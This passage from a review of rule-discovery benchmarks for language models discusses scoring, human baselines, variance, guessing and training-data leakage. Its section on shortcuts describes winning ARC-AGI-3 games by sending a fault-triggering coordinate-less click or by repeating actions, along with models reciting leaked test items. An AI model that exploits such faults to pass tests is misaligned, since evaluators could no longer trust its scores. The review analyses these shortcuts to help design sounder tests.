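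where *t* is the number of attempts the model used and *n* is the number needed to try every possibility. If *n* is nine, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the second scores 0.44, and success on the ninth scores 0. Separately, the model describes the rule in its own words, and a judge marks the description 0, 1 or 2.

Across six models and eight kinds of task, the two scores tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.54. For the seven people who took part, the correlation was 0.85. On the tasks with hidden steps, the models' correlation was only 0.36, which could be due to chance. Several models, most clearly Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, gave an almost entirely wrong description of the rule but still acted more successfully than people who understood it equally badly.

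Zheng and colleagues identified copying as one way to do this. They varied how many useful accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received. On most tasks, scores rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it. In one task, where the guardian's class determines which property its role controls, scores peaked when there were still too few accounts to determine the rule, then fell as more were added. A player who picked one of the weapons mentioned in the accounts would show the same pattern, because a guess is more likely to be right when fewer weapons are listed.

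Models could also name the right answer but fail to carry it out. When GPT-5.4-mini was asked directly for the right weapon or procedure, its accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than its action score on the tasks with hidden steps, and 10 points higher on the others. The action score gives full credit for success on the first attempt and some credit for later successes, so it should be at least as high as the accuracy if the model made no errors in carrying out the quest. Qwen3.5-27B's action score was 11 points higher than its accuracy on the tasks with hidden steps. This may be because the action score gave credit for later attempts, while the direct question allowed only one answer.

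### Judging a stated rule

Zheng and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to judge whether a description like "bigger weapons for rangers" matches the true rule, and checked it against two people who marked 99 of the same descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model agreed with the two people at 0.84 and 0.79, about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80). The model also marked descriptions written by Qwen3.5-27B itself, but it doesn't seem to have favoured them, since they received some of the lowest scores.

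This check covers short rules with a known correct version. Judging is harder when a description is right about every case the player could meet but differs from the official wording, or when it gets one condition right and adds two false ones. Qiu and colleagues, and Louapre in the card game Eleusis, avoided some of this difficulty by converting the description into a program and running it on new cases. The conversion can introduce errors, since a language model usually writes the program.

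Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, replaced the judge with a student. One model, the scientist, runs up to ten experiments in a simulated setting such as the growth of dugongs or the spread of a disease. It then writes an explanation of limited length. A second model, the novice, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without seeing any of the data. The measure is

standardised error = (ε − ε₀) / σ₀

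where *ε* is the error of the predictions, *ε₀* is the error from always predicting the average outcome, and *σ₀* is a measure of how much outcomes vary. Zero means that the predictions were no better than the average, and negative values are better.

With GPT-4o in both roles, the novice predicted less accurately than the scientist. Explanations helped with the dugongs but helped little in a setting about moral judgments. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to knowledge that the explanations did not convey. The novice may also have failed to use a good explanation, as GPT-4 did with its own grammar rules. Giving the novice a correct explanation written by a person would show how much of the error comes from the novice.

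The poor result on moral judgments may also reflect the setting itself. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses BoxingGym's scores but leaves out the moral setting and one about emotions. In both, a language model plays the human participants, and the paper argues that they test how well an agent elicits that model's preferences rather than how well it discovers a mechanism.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

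In most games, the model explores and plays for the win at the same time, so its score covers both. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate them. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of strategy games. The agent first explores a world with no goal and no score, and can restart it whenever it likes. When it decides that it is ready, it takes one of three tests:

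| Test | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden region | picks the missing part of the final screen from six options | 1 or 0 |
| Changed rule | reports the moment at which one of the world's rules changes | 1 if exact, less if late, 0 if early |
| Planning | brings part of the grid into a given arrangement, with no restarts | 1 or 0 |

The agent knows which kind of test is coming but not its details. A program can mark every answer, so no judge has to read a description of the rule. Extra exploration carries no penalty, and an accidental win during exploration earns no credit. But a wrong answer can still have several causes. For example, an agent might understand a world but fail the planning test because it plans badly. An agent could also pass the hidden-region test one time in six by guessing.

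Warrier and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people outscored all of them on every kind of test. The exploration records suggest that people's use of restarts was one reason. People restarted every world at least once and tended to repeat similar actions afterwards, which lets a player see what a single change does, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43. In the hidden-region test, models also tended to keep relying on rules they had learned earlier, even after recognising that the new screens contradicted them.

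### The ARC-AGI-3 efficiency formula

AutumnBench charges nothing for exploration, while in ARC-AGI-3 every action can lower the score. If a model completes level *l* in *a* actions and the human reference is *h* actions, the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report gives the level score as

Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ/aₗ)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, because level *l* has weight *l*. The score for a game is the smaller of two numbers:

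(sum of l × Sₗ over all levels) / (sum of l over all levels)

(sum of l over completed levels) / (sum of l over all levels)

The second number prevents a fast player from making up for levels it never finished. The final result is the average over all games.

As printed, the formula caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level could score up to 1.32, but the same report's text gives the maximum as 1.15. Ning and colleagues square the ratio first, so that Sₗ = min((hₗ/aₗ)², 1.15), which matches the text. The two versions differ only for players faster than the reference.

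For example, a model might complete the first three levels of a five-level game. The levels are weighted 1 to 5, so those three account for 6 of the total weight of 15. The table gives the model's score under the WITNESS version, multiplied by 100.

| Actions used on each completed level | Level score | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| half the human count | 1.15 | 40 |
| the human count | 1 | 40 |
| twice the human count | 0.25 | 10 |
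| five times the human count | 0.04 | 1.6 |

A model that completes three levels at the human count scores 6/15, or 40. At twice the count, each level earns a quarter of its credit and the score falls to 10. At half the count, the score would be 46, but it is capped at 40 for three completed levels. A score of 10 can therefore mean that a model completed three levels at twice the human count, or that it completed only two, the first at the human count and the second at twice that count.

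Ending a run at five times the human count can lower a model's score substantially, because the model also loses the levels after the slow one. The foundation argues that the difference is negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4% of its credit, but that accounts only for the slow level itself. Suppose a model plays four levels of a five-level game at the human count but needs six times the count on level 2, where it works out how the game behaves. It would score 87 without the cut-off but 7 with it, because it would keep credit only for level 1.

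### The dispute over counting actions

The ARC Prize Foundation defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so by its definition the test should also measure the number of actions taken. Counting actions penalises a program that tries everything until something works. It also provides a common unit for comparing people and models, and in many real settings each action uses resources or carries a risk.

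Battleday and colleagues do not score efficiency in DiG-bench, because they want to see whether players will set up informative situations that do not lead directly to the goal. The ARC-AGI-3 formula can penalise such exploration heavily. If the human reference for a level is 10 actions and a player takes 4 more to confirm a hypothesis that was already correct, the level score falls from 1 to 0.51. But the reference includes the human testers' own exploration, so the formula penalises only what goes beyond it.

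The DiG-bench results suggest that step counts can miss a large difference in how many games players win. On levels that both completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 46 steps on average and people took 49. But without being given the rules, Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, while people won them all. The step comparison leaves out every level on which Gemini got stuck, where its trouble in finding the rules would appear.

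At its highest reasoning setting and with the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. If so, measuring efficiency adds little to a count of completed levels for such models, though it still lowers the score of a program that searches blindly.

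Action efficiency is also a narrow measure, because it doesn't count reasoning. Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they solved.

Alternatively, a benchmark can give players a separate phase or mode for exploration, as AutumnBench does with its first phase and DiG-bench does with its creative mode. A designer could still count actions in the part that follows to measure how well a player uses a rule, and report the number of experiments separately to show how much evidence the player needed.

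### Which people a model has to match

"Human level" means something different in each of these tests.

| Test | Who took part | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| DiG-bench | volunteers, many from academic and puzzle-solving circles | at least one person beat each game on a first attempt |
| ARC-AGI-3 | paid members of the public, about ten per game | median number of actions among those who completed the level |
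| WITNESS | team members who had not seen the rules | average number of actions in successful plays |
| AutumnBench | 517 people recruited online | 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem |
| HERO'S JOURNEY | two linguists and five online workers | average score |

DiG-bench's standard shows that a game can be won, but not that a typical person could win it. Some players spent over an hour on a game or used pen and paper. A single model that wins 50 games is being compared with the best result from a group of people. The equivalent figure for models, which takes the best result among the eight on each game, is 57 out of 70.

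ARC-AGI-3 has a similar gap between what some people can do and what most people do. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve 100% of the games, because at least two testers finished each one. In the published records for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers who tried r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

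OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games, which is consistent with those records because an unfinished game still earns credit for its completed levels. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings was not far below the average tester's, although it looks poor compared with the claim that people can solve every game.

The median in the scoring formula includes only testers who completed the level, so on a hard level it may be the median of a small, capable group. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player and changed to the median because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody could reasonably meet. This change and the higher limit of 115% per level together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

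AutumnBench's human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because many online participants made little effort. But on a problem scored 1 or 0, the human score is perfect as long as five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had only one attempt, so a fairer comparison would give each model 20 attempts as well and take the same percentile.

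### How the number of levels changes the ranking

GPT-6 Astra Pro overtook Fable 5 on WITNESS when the score covered all 20 levels. Ning and colleagues also scored the same runs in other ways, and the table shows the results for the four highest-scoring models. All columns except the last use the usual limits. In the shortest-solution column, the reference is the fewest actions that could solve the level instead of the human reference.

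| Model | Levels solved, of 1,700 | First 5 levels | All 20 levels | First 5, against the shortest solution | First 5, no upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 414 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 20.9 | 156.3 |
| Opus 5 | 405 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 21.2 | 210.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 399 | 29.8 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 224.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 389 | 27.6 | 11.3 | 17.6 | 182.7 |

The models solved almost the same number of levels, but Fable 5 ranks first in one scoring column and last in two. Opus 5 leads narrowly when scored against the shortest solution, and Astra Pro leads in the remaining two columns.

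The weights explain much of the change between 5 and 20 levels. The weights from 1 to 20 add up to 210, and the first five levels contribute only 15. A model that matches the human count on those five levels and then stops scores 100 on the short version and 7 on the long one. The ten games that Astra Pro finished could account for up to 11.8 of its 12.8 points. The long score therefore depends mostly on a few very successful runs, while the short score is closer to a measure of how quickly a model learns new rules.

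Scores without an upper limit are harder to interpret, because one level solved in very few actions, for example by a lucky path on a small grid, can outweigh many ordinary ones. An upper limit prevents this, but it also hides real differences between models that all use fewer actions than people.

### Single runs and spending limits

Ning and colleagues had five runs per game, so they could measure how much each model's score varied. On the first five levels, the standard deviation between runs was 3.7 points for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Opus 5. Fable 5's lead of 5.8 points over Opus 5 is about three times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Opus 5's lead of 0.8 points over Astra Pro is smaller than its standard error, so their ranking could easily reverse if the test were repeated.

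Even larger gaps would be unreliable if each model were run only once. Kimi K3 averaged 24.6 and Opus 4.8 averaged 22.8, but each model's score varied by about 4 points from run to run. If those averages are accurate, a single run of each would rank the two models in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time. The choice of games is also partly chance, which repeating the runs doesn't remove, and a different set of 17 might favour another model.

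Cost is a common reason for single runs, including those in AutumnBench. Yin and colleagues left some powerful models, such as o3-pro, out of Oracle because they were too expensive. They also acknowledge that Oracle lacks a statistical analysis, so the margins of error in its ranking are unknown.

Spending and time limits can change the score. In DiG-bench, a run that reaches its limit counts as a loss, even if the model was still making progress. The limit was $200 per game for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, $100 for GPT-5.5, and 12 hours for the open models. A model that explores slowly but well might win only with a higher limit, and an open model's result may depend partly on server speed.

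Publishing the number of runs that reached a limit would let readers see how much the limits could have affected the results. If a model won 30 of 70 games and ran out of money in 10 others, it would have won between 30 and 40 without the limit.

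## Guessing, memorised answers and training on similar tasks

A model can score points without working out a rule. It may guess, remember the answer from its training data, or recognise a task similar to ones it was trained on. Static question sets have all these weaknesses. Interactive tests remove some of them, but others reappear in a different form.

### Options that give the answer away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. If the wrong options contained no clues to the answer, the model would score no better than chance. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the model closed.

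| Test | Chance | Options only | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag, choosing how a text continues | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro did not solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and the trained model could often tell them from the right answer.

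These figures show what a model could exploit, and models may normally exploit less. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can also see the question may ignore clues in the options.

Answer matching avoids the clues that multiple-choice options give by having the model write its own answer, which a second model checks against the correct one. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well each format agreed with a reliable automatic check of free answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because multiple choice gave credit for answers the model couldn't produce by itself.

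A static test can therefore fix the problem of guessing without becoming interactive. Most rule-discovery tests don't have this problem, because the model has to state a rule or win a game. Guessing can still be a problem when a test offers a choice of answers, as AutumnBench does when the agent picks the missing part of a screen from six options.

### Test questions in the training data

Requiring free-form answers doesn't help if the model has already seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and the software let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt.

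Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions. A problem counted only if the model reproduced both the question and the answer word for word, apart from differences in spacing and capital letters. One reproduced problem kept the original's misspelling "examble".

The paper then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 tests. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points. The adjustment probably underestimates ERNIE, which could have solved some of those problems without having memorised them. But it misses leaks that leave no exact copy. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can all carry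 a test's content into training after the original questions are filtered out.

Leaks also affect tests in which an agent acts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces. A musician could suggest plausible ranges too, so this is weak evidence by itself. A comparison with the previous model provides stronger evidence. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes an earlier study in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden requirement, and Kimi K3.1 kept following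 the original requirement.

The same could happen in a rule-discovery game. A model that had already read the rule of a public game could run a few experiments it didn't need, or none, and then play well.

### What a guess is worth

A random guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being correct. The nexiom machine has 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, so one guess has about a 3% chance if all the combinations are equally likely.

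That advantage disappears if the test allows many guesses. If *N* rules are equally likely, the chance that one of *k* different guesses is right is *k/N*. Ten different guesses on the nexiom machine succeed 31% of the time, compared with 25% for a single guess on a four-option question. If any correct guess counts, regardless of how many wrong ones came before it, the score doesn't distinguish a player who found the rule by experiment from one who guessed it by luck.

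FALSIFYBENCH and the number-triple games of Jhaveri and colleagues allow repeated guesses. WILT accepts only one, and Louapre's version of Eleusis deducts points for wrong guesses.

A model can win Wason's task by guessing, even though the number of possible rules is infinite, because designers pick rules that people find natural, and a language model is good at predicting those. GPT-4o's nine wins in 80 number-triple games, for example, all came from guesses it made before running a test. A simple way to measure this effect is to ask each model for a guess at the start. The designer can then subtract the success rate of these guesses from the final score.

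Guessing can also earn points on tests that score predictions. If a model must say whether each of eight new scenes fits the rule, guessing gets half of them right on average. Giving credit only when all eight answers are right lowers the chance of earning credit by guessing to 1 in 256, but a model that knows the rule then gets no credit if it makes one mistake.

### Random play and search

A player can explore a game without a hypothesis about the rule. It can guess by pressing keys at random, or search more methodically by recording every screen it has seen and every action it has tried there, then going on to actions it hasn't tried.

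In an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, a search program with no language model solved far more levels than an agent built on one. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the search program solved a median of 16 levels of the preview's private games in eight-hour runs. The language-model agent solved five, and a random player solved six within 4,000 actions per game.

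The ARC Prize Foundation later required that random play almost never solve a level, but a check based on random play could easily miss other simple strategies. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that repeating actions won seven of the 25 public games. If a game has five keys and a level can be solved by pressing one of them ten times, a random player has about a 1 in 10 million chance of making those ten presses in a row. The other 18 public games could be "won" on a local copy of the software by sending a click without coordinates, which triggered a fault. Neither trick is known to work on the private games.

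Ning and colleagues used stricter filters for their WITNESS path puzzles. Because their program lists every possible path, it can calculate the exact probability that random play wins. It rejected a level if this probability was above 0.4%, if the shortest solution took fewer than five actions, or if any of several simple strategies that ignore the rule could solve it. These filters, together with a requirement that each level depend on its rule, removed 97% of the candidate levels and left 760.

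A player can still win by luck under a 0.4% limit. If the limit applies to each submitted path, a player who submits 50 random paths within the 300 actions allowed on a level could win up to 18% of the time, because 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18. Such a win would add little to the score, which depends on the square of action efficiency, but it would open the next level and count fully in a tally of levels solved.

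The filters also affect which rules remain in the test. A language model played each finished game without being told the rule, and Ning and colleagues dropped 5 of their 42 candidate rules, mostly because models could not learn them. Such filtering removes puzzles that are impossible or badly explained. It may also remove some rules that people could find but current models could not, which would make the models look slightly better than they are.

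### Private games and newly generated rules

The usual defence against memorised answers is to keep the test private, but a private test becomes less reliable as it is reused. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), entrants in four competitions had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, because entrants can keep the changes that raise it. Hidden tasks can also be solved by search. Together, the entries in the 2020 competition solved 49% of them, all with some form of brute-force search through possible programs.

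For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. This makes leaks harder to detect, because when a model does better on the public games, those games may have leaked or may just be easier. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the games were public, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that their training may have included the games. Its experiments hid the name of the test and of each game, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens.

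DiG-bench has 21 public games, three from each tier of difficulty, and 49 private ones. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won a similar share of both. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out months before anyone could have read the public games, so this result shows that the two sets are about equally hard, but not that the public games are safe from memorisation. If a future model wins a much larger share of the public games than of the private ones, it has probably memorised some of them. With only 21 public games, though, the gap would have to be more than about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance.

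A designer can also replace old games with new ones. In WITNESS, a program turns a description of a rule into a playable game. It writes two versions of the rule-checking code independently and compares them on test boards, which catches ambiguous descriptions and coding errors. It then compares the new rule with all the earlier ones and discards it if it is too similar. This makes it easy to replace the games in the private set, but Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot guarantee a rule is new to a model trained on much of the internet. All the rules also concern paths on a grid, so a model can become familiar with the type of game even if every rule is new.

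### Altered laws of physics

Simulated-science tests are especially vulnerable to memorisation, because a model may have memorised the law before it runs an experiment. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave fourteen models only the input and output quantities of the formulas in 118 problems from current research. Every model could reproduce the best published formula in at least three of five attempts for 11 of the problems, while no model could for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most, at 44% of the formulas.

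Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, make recall insufficient by changing the laws. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them:

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

An altered version might use r^1.5 instead. The units of the constant *G* change too, so that the equation stays physically consistent. The researchers made 108 altered laws from 12 familiar ones. "Easy" laws have one or two changes, and "medium" and "hard" ones add more. The agent chooses values such as the masses and the distance, sees the result, and finally submits an equation. In the simplest setting, it measures the law directly. In the most complex setting, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work out the law using other equations it is given.

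GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, recovering 76% of the laws on average.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Hard law in a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 69% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 1% |

When GPT-5 could measure the laws directly, its score hardly changed as they moved further from the originals. If it had relied on remembered laws, it should have done much worse. The weaker models' scores did fall, but the more heavily altered laws are also more complicated, so the fall doesn't prove that those models depended on memory.

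Memory can still help an agent when a law has been altered. The agent knows which quantities matter and roughly what form the equation takes, and may need to find only the changed exponent. Partial credit can reward this knowledge directly. In the part of their test that uses altered formulas, Huang, Liu and colleagues give half marks for the published form without any of the new terms. An agent that recalled every published formula and discovered nothing would therefore score 50%, while GPT-6 averaged 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59%. Zheng, Tam and colleagues have published their altered laws, so a later model could memorise those as well.

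*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares original and altered versions of each law, with the same inputs, ranges and measurements. It has one collection of 20 classic laws and another of 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. The table gives the average success of nine models that received four fixed observations and had to find the exact equation.

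| Collection | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| Relations from recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Many equations fit any four observations, so a model that finds the exact classic law has probably recognised it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws also keep models from accepting altered versions. The zero result on altered classic laws is consistent with this, since models sometimes recovered altered relations that they had no reason to know. But the two collections contain different equations, and the altered classic laws may be harder to identify from four points.

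Letting the models choose their own experiments helped only a little. The best result on the altered classic laws was one success in 60 runs, or 1.7%. This is far below GPT-5's 76% on NewtonBench, partly because NewtonBench's scoring disregards the values of the constants, while SciGame requires accurate predictions as well as the exact equation.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) moves further from known physics by simulating worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. The strongest of eleven leading models passed only half of these worlds, and consistently failed when part of a world's structure was hidden.

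### Taking away the background information

Another approach keeps the law but hides what it is about. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents the same 97 physics problems with four levels of information. At the first level, the agent reads a description of the situation and of each variable. The second removes the description of the situation, the third also removes the meanings of the variables, and the last replaces names such as *m* with labels such as "var_1". The agent may run up to 100 experiments at every level. The table shows the share of equations each model recovered.

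| Model | Full information | No description of the situation | No meanings | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

All three models lost about half their score between the first level and the last. In its successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 11 experiments with full information and 21 with none, so it used more experiments to make up for the missing information.

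The drop measures how much a model depends on the description, which can help even a model that has not memorised the problem. With full information, a good physicist could derive many of the equations without running an experiment or remembering the particular problem. The last level is therefore the best measure of discovery from data, and the gap between levels shows how much of a score on a richly described task may come from background knowledge.

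The problems also came from an existing collection, so hiding the names doesn't make them new. Chen and colleagues list the fixed set as a limitation. In 2026, Ning and colleagues tested the much newer Qwen3.8-27B on the last level, and it solved 45%. That could be because the model is better at discovery or because it had seen the equations in training.

### Training on 22 games with hidden rules

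A developer can also train a model on games that resemble the test without leaking any test games. Ning and colleagues openly did this when they trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on 22 WITNESS games whose rules did not appear in the private test.

In each of 30 rounds of training, the model played every game eight times. It earned 1 point for each level it solved and half a point for finishing a game, and lost 0.005 points each time the harness called it. It earned nothing for stating the right rule. The training then made choices from better-than-average plays of a game more likely and choices from worse ones less likely.

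On the 17 private games, training raised the model's score from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels it solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. Ning and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for the tests before and after training. With reasoning at its highest setting, the untrained model scored 6.4, so training raised the score less than extended reasoning did.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve, even on the games it trained on. The method learns from differences between plays of the same game, and a model that fails nearly every time produces few such differences.

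The researchers also gave the larger model four outside tests, this time with reasoning on.

| Test | What it measures | Before training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | messages decrypted exactly | 73.8% | 4.8 |
| PhysGym, no names | equations recovered | 44.7% | 3.4 |
| WILT | listed hypotheses eliminated by the first five trials | 86.3% | 2.3 |
| Number triples of Jhaveri and colleagues | tests that do not fit the model's own hypothesis | 50.7% | 6.1 |

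The mean gain was 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). This average combines the first two tests, which measure success, with two that measure how the model experiments, and more negative tests don't always lead to more correct rules. Only the gains on CipherBank and WILT are clearly distinguishable from zero individually.

### Learning to discover or becoming familiar with the games

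After training, the model solved about six levels per play in one training game, up from about one. It improved this much both on the boards it had practised and on new boards with the same rule, so it had not simply memorised boards. It also improved on games that combined trained rules in new ways and on games with entirely new rules.

A model can do better on a new rule without getting better at finding rules, because it may have learned to read the board, plan a path or use the harness's notes. The rule cards, which state a game's rule in the prompt, help separate these skills from rule discovery. The table shows how many of 40 runs cleared the first five levels of the eight public validation games, which were not used in training.

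| Model | No rule card | Rule card |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 6 |
| After ten rounds of training | 7 | 31 |

Training helped a great deal when the model knew the rule but very little when it had to find the rule itself, so most of what it learned in those ten rounds was how to act on a rule. Better play could also account for much of the gain on the private games. The outside tests are better evidence that the model also learned something about discovery, because they have no boards or paths, but the gains on them are small. Ning and colleagues also did not test whether reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, would raise the same scores.

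A more direct test would train a second copy of the model on the same 22 games, but with the rules in its prompt. This copy would get the same practice at reading boards and planning paths, but none at finding rules. If both copies then did equally well on new games with hidden rules, the original training would have mainly taught the model to play. If the copy that had to find the rules improved more, that would be good evidence that rule discovery can be trained.

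Another check would be to test models on games that look like the training games but follow different rules. A model that relies on familiarity should do worse on these than on games that look completely new, much as models that had learned the classic laws failed on altered versions of them. If the model has learned to experiment, it should revise its hypothesis after the first result that doesn't fit.

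The same question applies to leading models, whose developers don't publish their training tasks. Battleday and colleagues speculate that recent models can work out so many new games because they were trained on a vast range of interactive tasks, and many short games resemble something they have practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier grid puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is the puzzles' standard colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test's name.

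The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and it tries to keep systems prepared specially for its games out of its official ranking. It can refuse a harness built for them, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Outsiders can only compare such a model's scores on familiar kinds of game with its scores on kinds that no earlier test has used.

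## Whether scores carry over to other tests and to research

If a model wins most of the games in a rule-discovery test without having seen them in training, it has found the rules of those games. Whether it would also find rules elsewhere, such as in a laboratory, is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

A test's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). They should also predict performance outside the test (predictive validity). Psychologists developed these checks for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Applying them to rule discovery means checking whether interactive scores differ from static ones across models, and whether models with high scores do better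 at real research.

Designers of language-model tests often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests at leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| defined what the test measures | 78.2% |
| gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| compared the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
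| compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed, and fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. Most rule-discovery tests for language models came out after the period the review covered, but they share some of these faults. Many rely on one run per game, and most measure a mixture of abilities. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes games in which players "must perceive, plan, and act across multiple steps". Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these abilities separately.

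They also warn against claiming more than a result supports. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, a score on hidden-rule games supports claims about such games more directly than claims about scientific discovery.

### Interactive scores and general capability

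If interactive tests always ranked models in the same order as static ones, a cheap static test could replace an expensive interactive one for ranking models. Scores on existing tests agree closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of tests rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But some pairs shared only five models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.98.

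Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to 156 models and ten tests, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Two of the tests are interactive. Terminal-Bench had a correlation of 0.83 with the common factor, and τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, had a correlation of 0.82. The static MMLU-Pro also had a correlation of 0.83, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had the lowest at 0.77. Interaction alone therefore doesn't make a test measure something different, but neither interactive test is mainly about finding a hidden rule.

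Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes games that come closer to interactive rule discovery. In BALROG, a collection of games, players must work out some of the mechanics, although the instructions explain many of the rules. BALROG's weight on the main component of the scores was 0.27, close to the 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The Factorio Learning Environment, in which agents build factories in a video game, had a high weight on a second, much weaker component, as did other agent tasks. Claude models scored highest on this second component, but it was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

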